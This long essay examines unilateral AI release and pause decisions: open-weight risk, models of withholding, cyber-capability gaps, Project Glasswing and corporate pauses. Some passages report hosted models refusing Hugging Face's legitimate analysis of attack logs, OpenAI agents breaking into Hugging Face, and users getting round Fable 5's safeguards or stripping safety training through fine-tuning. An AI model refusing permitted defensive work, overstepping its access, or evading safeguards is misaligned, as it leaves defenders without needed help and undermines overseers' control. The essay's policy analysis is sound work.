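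Irreversibility makes this worse because open weights stay available for good, whereas a hosted model can be withdrawn and then no longer counts as something people can already use. With open weights, the standard of comparison for new releases can rise but hardly ever fall, and the developer most willing to publish raises it for everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The cautious company can then truthfully say that publishing its own model would add little. This extends the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic developer's release makes later releases by less optimistic developers look safe.

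Better defences can make a model less dangerous to release. If most software owners use AI to find and patch flaws in their software, publishing a model that finds such flaws is less dangerous than it was a year before. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring how much risk each release adds.

The choice of comparison matters too. An open model may be no more capable than a hosted one and still be more dangerous, because the hosted model's developer can watch for abuse and block users. The standard also covers only misuse. It would have given little reason to object to ChatGPT, whose abilities were already on sale, and would not have covered the launch's effect on competitors.

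### What do people gain from open weights?

Open weights let users make decisions that a few companies would otherwise make for them, such as what a model will and won't do. Users can, for example, adapt a model to a language that its developer had no commercial reason to support. Open weights also help researchers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. Researchers also need models without safety filters for some studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, including how they insult one another.

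Variety may also be safer, because when thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once, as happened when researchers found flaws in widely used computer chips in 2018. Kapoor and colleagues think people who adapt open models will make products less alike. But Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can also spread to everything built on it, and nobody can make all its users install a fix.

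The strongest argument for openness is that withholding weights may also have effects that are hard to reverse. If only a few companies control the best models for long enough, they may gain wealth and political influence that nobody can easily take away. However, it is uncertain how much open weights would help. The *International AI Safety Report* says it is unclear whether they increase or reduce competition, and few people can afford the computers needed to run the largest models.

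Companies can provide some of these benefits without publishing weights, by giving outside researchers deep access to models hosted on company servers. That helps with safety research but does little about concentrated power, because the company still chooses who gets access. The case for publishing weights is strongest for models well below the frontier, which add little danger and already offer most of the benefits to research, privacy and local adaptation.

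### How developers decide now

In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first open language models since GPT-2 for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models less than four weeks later, on 5 August. In a test designed for open weights, its staff acted as attackers might and trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

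*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Leading Chinese open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance it. Testing before release was a good use of a delay, because a bad result could have stopped the release. But as the computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026, such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

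Testing a model with its safeguards intact would reveal much less. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that the gap between what a model does with safeguards and what it can do without them grows with the model's size. Removing dangerous material from the training text lasts better than safety training because users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, but they can still supply the missing information when they use the model.

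Mira Murati, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, now runs Thinking Machines, which released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. The company plans to start with options such as monitored access for vetted defenders, and to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It notes that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish later as defences improve, but they will improve only if defenders use the time to strengthen them.

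Thinking Machines tested its model Inkling, had four outside organisations test it, and trained a version to bring out its most harmful abilities. It concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It accepted that this comparison was not enough on its own, and also considered whether Inkling's ease of use might make harmful abilities more accessible. The company published this account about two weeks after the release, so outsiders could not object to its reasoning beforehand. It may not publish its later models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

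DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that makes marginal risk a formal rule. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns a model to one of three tiers in each area. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the area concerned | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
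|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best hosted models | Analysis against DeepSeek's limits on unacceptable risk, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best hosted models | Committee approval, and written evidence that the remaining risk is well below those limits |

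DeepSeek assesses hosted access and open weights separately, and it removes the safeguards that its own servers provide when testing any model it may publish (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026)). Both practices are sound responses to the irreversibility of publishing weights. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before making its weights public, so two leading Chinese developers have now accepted that some models need more than the usual checks.

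The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own teams, and invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. The committee might be a good check on one enthusiastic manager, but it is a weaker check on optimism that the whole company shares.

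The tiers also shift as other models improve. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best hosted model scores 80, which puts a DeepSeek model scoring 70 in L2. If those scores rise to 75 and 95 over the next year, the same DeepSeek model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. That makes sense for DeepSeek alone, since withholding a model achieves little when people can download a better one. But if every developer follows the same rule, each release makes the next one easier to approve. DeepSeek's limits on unacceptable risk could stop this, as long as it doesn't raise them when a competitor publishes something more dangerous.

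## How much time does holding a model back buy?

A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, so waiting has option value. How much everyone else gains depends on the substitute time, which is how long people without the model need to get a comparable one elsewhere, and on what defenders do in that time. If a developer waits a year to release a model that is good at hacking, but a rival publishes an equally good one after five months, everyone else gets only five months to prepare.

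The substitute time is shorter when there are several ways to obtain a model. Suppose a criminal group could steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or wait for another developer to publish an equivalent. Each route would take three years on average, does not depend on the other two, and, until it succeeds, is as likely to do so at one time as at any other. The group needs only one route to succeed, so it would get a substitute after one year on average.

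### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that restricting access to a model can delay the wrong people. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may find a way around the restriction, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program often cannot. Commey therefore analyzes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who look for substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who misuse an AI model mainly when it is easy to get; and defenders.

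The developer in the model chooses among four policies for its AI system. It can keep the system on its own servers under controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them at once with almost no safeguards. Expert users can remove the safeguards, but casual users may not bother.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays the same however long they have waited, so a group with a yearly rate of λ waits 1/λ years on average. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. The restriction therefore keeps defenders waiting about four and a half months longer, on average, than sophisticated adversaries.

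Commey then adds up the time for which each group can expect to have a substitute, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

The baseline ρ is 0.35, so access a year from now is worth about 70 per cent of access today. Under a restriction, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for both if the developer publishes at once. The formula rises with λ, so a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

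As Commey stresses, this does not show that publishing is better. Adversaries may also get more out of the model. In the baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so publication adds that fraction of the model's value to what the group could otherwise expect to have by then. After six months, publication adds 0.68 units for adversaries and 0.67 for defenders. After a year, it adds 0.43 and 0.47, so defenders gain more. Opportunistic attackers would hardly ever find a substitute, so they gain nearly the full value at either date.

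### When do defenders get a head start?

Giving defenders the model first creates a head start only if they install protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the developer publishes after τ years, the chance of this is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average. A two-week window then succeeds 9 per cent of the time, a two-month window 32 per cent, and even an unlimited one only 72 per cent. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

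The model also assigns every open-weight policy a one-time penalty for irreversibility, which in the baseline is 0.38 with safeguards and 0.52 without. It adds up the harm from ordinary misuse separately, year by year. Controlled access has no one-time penalty in the baseline, although Commey notes that a break-in at the provider or political interference could also do lasting damage.

Commey compared the policies at the baseline and at 2,048 other combinations of assumptions:

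| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the baseline, a defenders-first window of 1.72 years scores only 0.045 higher than the next-best option. Delaying publication by that long reduces the discounted penalty for irreversibility from 0.38 to about 0.21. Without that reduction, publishing immediately with safeguards would score higher than waiting, so the ranking depends on a penalty that nobody has measured.

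No policy is best in every case because each suits a different level of danger. When there is very little opportunistic misuse, safeguards mainly hinder legitimate users, so publishing with almost none is best. As misuse rises, the best policy becomes safeguarded weights and then, as it rises further, a window for defenders. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. The shares in the table depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 8 per cent of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and 32 per cent when he widens them.

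The model leaves out option value in the strict sense, because the developer sets the release date at the start and learns nothing while waiting. A real developer can extend the wait if repairs are running late, so waiting is worth more than it is in the model, as long as the developer is willing to extend it.

### How far behind are open models?

The easiest substitute to observe is a rival's open-weight model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of how far such models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

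AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a newer estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, based on an index of hacking ability.

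| Open-weight model | Who measured it, and how | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several tests combined | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, index | 6–7 months |

These gaps are between release dates, so the substitute time for a particular group could be shorter or longer. A spy agency might steal a closed model before an open one matches it. A small criminal group might wait longer, because a large open model can be hard to run. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. AISI also did not assume that open models would match the latest closed ones as quickly, because Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April.

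An open-weight release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, which removes much of the difference in how long they take to find a substitute. It also limits what a head start can achieve. In Commey's formula, even an unlimited window succeeds only 59 per cent of the time if adversaries take seven months on average to find a substitute, and 45 per cent if they take four.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

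On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and warned that similar abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound formidable. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to generate publicity, but thought the caution was justified this time. An Anthropic researcher said they had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and Willison found what appeared to be the fix in OpenBSD's public records. In Anthropic's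 own tests, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws there, and reviewers had checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

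Anthropic expected that number to rise, because maintainers normally have 90 days to act and Anthropic could not see every repair. But some maintainers were already overloaded and had asked it to send reports more slowly. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

Open-source maintainers therefore did not mainly lack access to a better model. In the three weeks before the update, companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies could work faster than the maintainers because they were repairing their own code. The same delay might have been more useful if the maintainers had had more money and staff.

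An installed repair gives lasting protection, so a short delay can do permanent good if the number of flaws is limited. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos gave "a huge but finite pool of flaws" as his optimistic scenario. If each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need another head start every time. Platformer said nobody knew whether Glasswing would protect critical systems, or for how long.

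On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, which would bring the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the best defensive tools. Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

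One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the first model of this class open to everyone. If Fable 5's filters flag a request as hacking, the request goes to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without that restriction. The public's nine-week wait ended because Anthropic judged its safeguards ready, although maintainers still had many flaws to fix. The release is defensible if the safeguards work, since most users then do not get the dangerous abilities.

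On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood somebody had found a way round the safeguards, but that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It restored access to Fable 5 at the end of the month (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could obey it because it had not released the models' weights.

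### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, June to August 2026

Four days after that order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open model at the time. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can develop an attack from a known flaw, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld, at 57. Ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement, its decision was still keeping a greater ability to develop attacks from people who relied on open models.

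Releasing a hosted model may help rivals catch up. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on answers from American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers were right, a developer that withholds its weights but sells access still shortens the time before a substitute appears.

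Restrictions on models can delay defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is an example of the problem Commey is concerned about, though one case does not show how often it happens. Commey suggests that developers could let vetted emergency teams bypass the safeguards, which would not require publishing any weights.

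Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap on that test less than three weeks later. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Subscribers could already use it on Z.ai's servers. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the page that accompanies the weights, says the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected", although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find flaws. Z.ai built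 it on the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training.

In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54 on ExploitBench, close to the 57 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that Anthropic's lead over open models on this skill lasted less than five months. Epoch AI's broader index gives a longer lead of 6 to 7 months. If that gap had held, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or early November.

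Two weeks was very little time for fixes. Z.ai's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to news.baeke.info (2026), but when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 it had disclosed only 53, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo. If maintainers needed two weeks to fix each serious flaw, as they had in the spring, even those who started immediately would have had no time left to get the fixes to users.

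Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, replied that the threat might be smaller than the alarm suggested, and cited Kimi K3's failure to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. But that result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3 scored 54 on the same test and Kimi K3 scored 32.

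In late October a run of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw it as the moment AI's hacking risks began to materialise. Lambert also thought people were putting much more effort into patching the internet, so the rise in disclosures may partly reflect defenders' work. The disclosures alone do not show whether open models found the flaws, or whether a longer delay in August would have helped.

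### The Claude that Anthropic did not release in 2022

Anthropic had held back a model once before, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022. In March 2023 the company said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, and was now offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. It was worried about a faster race between developers, which repairing software could not prevent.

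OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a substitute for Claude, about seven months later. If an early release of Claude would have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT did, holding Claude back postponed the rush to build chatbots by up to seven months. But Anthropic was little known, so its product might have attracted less attention.

Anthropic used the time for its own research, including a method of training a model to follow written principles, which it published in December 2022. But schools, regulators and most other safety researchers could not prepare for a product they had not heard of. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic told defenders what was coming, but its competitors found out too.

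Rumours about Claude may have brought ChatGPT's 2022 launch forward by about four months. If so, Anthropic's silence only partly worked, though public chatbots still arrived later than they would have if it had released Claude at once. After ChatGPT launched, holding Claude back until Anthropic opened it to customers in March 2023 did little except give OpenAI a head start.

### When did waiting alone help?

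The case for Anthropic's delay in 2026 is stronger than for its delay in 2022, because people who could repair software knew about it and had the model to help them. But part of what Anthropic withheld was soon on sale elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made its own large advance in April, scored 41 on ExploitBench, compared with 57 for Mythos Preview, but did slightly better on CAISI's hacking puzzles. CAISI tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off, whereas GPT-5.5's customers had to get past them. So Anthropic's decision made the most difference to attackers who wanted the most powerful attacks, or who needed a model that nobody could monitor.

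Z.ai had more power to cause a delay than its two-week wait suggests. The usual reason for not waiting, that somebody else will publish soon, was weak here because Kimi K3 was far behind GLM-5.3 at developing attacks and the closed models ahead of it had safeguards. For anyone who wanted a model with GLM-5.3's attack capabilities and no restrictions, Z.ai's choice was close to a decisive case, in which nobody else would release one. The company could probably have waited a few months before another open model made its restraint pointless, and maintainers could have used that time.

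If Z.ai had waited longer, it would have lost customers and delayed defenders who needed to run the model themselves. It could have reduced that delay by giving the weights to more defenders first. Commey recommends linking the release date to progress on repairs, such as tested patches and the number of important systems they protect. A developer can then release the model earlier or later depending on how repairs go. Setting the date in advance gives up much of the option value of holding the model back.

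## Can stopping or refusing alone be the same mistake?

When any one of several actors can block a joint undertaking, the most pessimistic of them decides for everyone, just as the most optimistic does when any one of them can release a model. Bostrom and colleagues call an actor who blocks alone a spoiler, and treat spoiling as the unilateralist's curse with "merely the sign reversed". One of their examples is a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

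In the United Nations Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block any non-procedural resolution alone. In the early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what is good for the world. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

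Suppose the five countries all want what is best for everyone, and judge resolutions with the same independent errors as the actors in the earlier model. Each country wrongly thinks a resolution worth +1 is harmful 16 per cent of the time, so at least one of them vetoes it 58 per cent of the time. At least one of five actors takes a step worth −1 equally often when anyone can act alone. But the veto stops almost every bad resolution. A resolution worth −1 passes only if all five countries wrongly think it is beneficial, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

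The remedy also mirrors the one for acting alone. A country's veto matters only if the other four would let the resolution pass, so it should treat their approval as evidence against its own doubts. With five countries, the best rule is for each to veto only if its estimate is below about −1.13. The chance that at least one country blocks the good resolution then falls from 58 to 8 per cent, while the chance that at least one blocks the bad resolution is still 95 per cent.

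### A company that stops does not block the others

An AI company that stops training new models has much less power than a country with a veto, because its rivals can carry on without it.

If one company stops by mistake, others can still act, which limits the damage. Suppose five companies can each take a step worth +1, and one wrongly rules it out. The chance that at least one of the other four takes it is still more than 99.9 per cent. But a lone stop also achieves little when it is right. If the step is worth −1, one company's withdrawal reduces the chance that any company takes it from 58 per cent to only 50 per cent.

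A stop can be a veto or a withdrawal, depending on which actors one counts. If the United States banned the training of more powerful models, it would be vetoing the plans of every American company. But it would only be withdrawing as one country among several, because Chinese developers could continue.

When companies agree to pause together, any one of them can spoil the pause by carrying on. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to the pause, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. The company most likely to break the pause is the one most optimistic about AI, so the original unilateralist's curse applies again.

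### OpenAI's board, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

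Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so the removal may not have been an attempt to lower AI risk.

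The directors consulted hardly anyone because they expected Altman to fight the decision. They told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only just before the announcement. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever. OpenAI took Altman back within the week. Parekh (2026) calls the episode "the Blip" in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

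The directors had a formal veto over Altman's leadership of OpenAI. But he and his staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, so the directors could only have ended OpenAI's part in it. The employees' reaction is weaker evidence that the board was wrong than their numbers make it seem, because many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

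Altman got his job back after five days, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board. Sutskever left six months later and founded Safe Superintelligence. The directors had also used OpenAI's strongest internal check and failed, so any later board would know that staff and investors could overturn a decision to fire the CEO.

### Trying to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted a way to slow down that did not require one company to go first. Their petition to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for an international effort to build the tools for this. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories in late July, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories include leading scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

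The petition says that society may need "the option to buy time". This applies option value to a whole industry, since the signatories want people to build a brake now and decide later whether to use it. The petition does not commit any company to stopping. Sutskever, who signed it as head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that such measures would work only if they were international, and that carrying them out badly could make things worse.

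Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that the break-in by its agents had forced it to pause model training. At least one company had therefore paused alone, though only after something had gone wrong.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, waiting now has an option value that it lacked in 2023.

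According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

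Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from jointly restricting what they sell, and a customer could see a joint slowdown that way. A company that slows down alone does not have this problem, so the threat of lawsuits pushes companies towards stopping alone, even though this achieves less.

### What did Anthropic's six weeks achieve?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and could be extended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race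 where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay gives everyone else a median of only 2 to 3 more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

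Anthropic may lose roughly six weeks of its lead, while the world gains 2 to 3 days to prepare. Neither figure includes the benefit Amodei emphasised, a better-protected and better-aligned model, which would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

Another of Anthropic's commitments could gain more time. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if developers did this throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The waits add up because they apply to each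 new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the pretraining delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, somebody would blow the whistle. This matters to Anthropic's rivals because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, a company has a reason to stop only if it can see that the other has stopped too. The outside evaluators whom Amodei has promised to admit could help rivals check whether the delay is real.

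A company that stopped alone would also achieve more if other companies copied it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He argues that a company could set the same example from second place.

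### Should a careful company leave the race?

Some critics think that companies which take the danger seriously should stop altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and opposes it in *Against SURA*. By his definition, companies worried about AI safety must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and worried employees should quit whatever their role. The view also holds that worried countries should restrict AI even if their rivals do not. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition and summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

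Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. He thinks it will probably fail, so people also need a Plan C. Under Plan C, the careful companies build the longest lead they can and pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before a less careful company catches up. Careful companies that have already left the race will have no lead to use.

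In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes Plan C using an idea from Alexander's earlier essays, that good arguments are an "asymmetric weapon" because they work better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. He thinks people should use methods that would make the world better if everybody used them, and that Plan C fails this test. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist case for racing, since both assume that AI is dangerous and that one's own side is good and must therefore win the race.

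Companies that follow Plan C may overestimate how careful they are, as the founders of AI labs may have done. But even if they are racing for a bad reason, it doesn't follow that one company stopping alone would make anyone safer.

Alexander replied that he also wants a bargain first, but that failing to get one does not oblige the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to give up on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and answers with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped one of these groups should reward the other.

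The cases differ because Ukraine would not destroy itself by winning, but a careful AI company might win the race and still lose control of its system. Whether the company should stay in the race therefore depends partly on how dangerous its own system would be. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines someone who thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if their own company builds it quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival does. If the company has one chance in three of finishing first, staying in the race carries about a 33 per cent risk of disaster, and leaving carries a 40 per cent risk.

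On those figures, the company should leave only if doing so would lower its rivals' risk by more than about 7 percentage points, perhaps by easing the race or persuading governments to act. But if the company has overrated its own care, and its system has a 35 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a reduction of less than 2 points would be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to help on balance, even if people have to fall back on Plan C.

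A company can also stop without leaving for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which a company stops work on more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others do not follow. Suppose the company loses 1 unit if nobody follows and gains 10 if the others do. The pause is then worth trying if the chance that they follow is above about 9 per cent. Keeping to the condition is harder. Irving points out that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

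Lifland and his colleagues favour a similar sequence for the United States. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

### Which of these choices can people undo?

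A conditional stop has option value only if the company or country can start again. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they would not forget about something so valuable. She compares this worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again.

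wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause could be very hard to reverse. On this view, recent progress has depended on a rush of investment, and once investors lost their enthusiasm, only the slow improvement of computer chips would be left to drive AI forward. That is a reasonable worry about a long pause by the whole industry, although people would still have the models and methods that already exist. It has little force against a short pause by one company, because its rivals would keep the technology moving. Such a company might permanently lose its own place at the frontier, however, if staff and customers went elsewhere.

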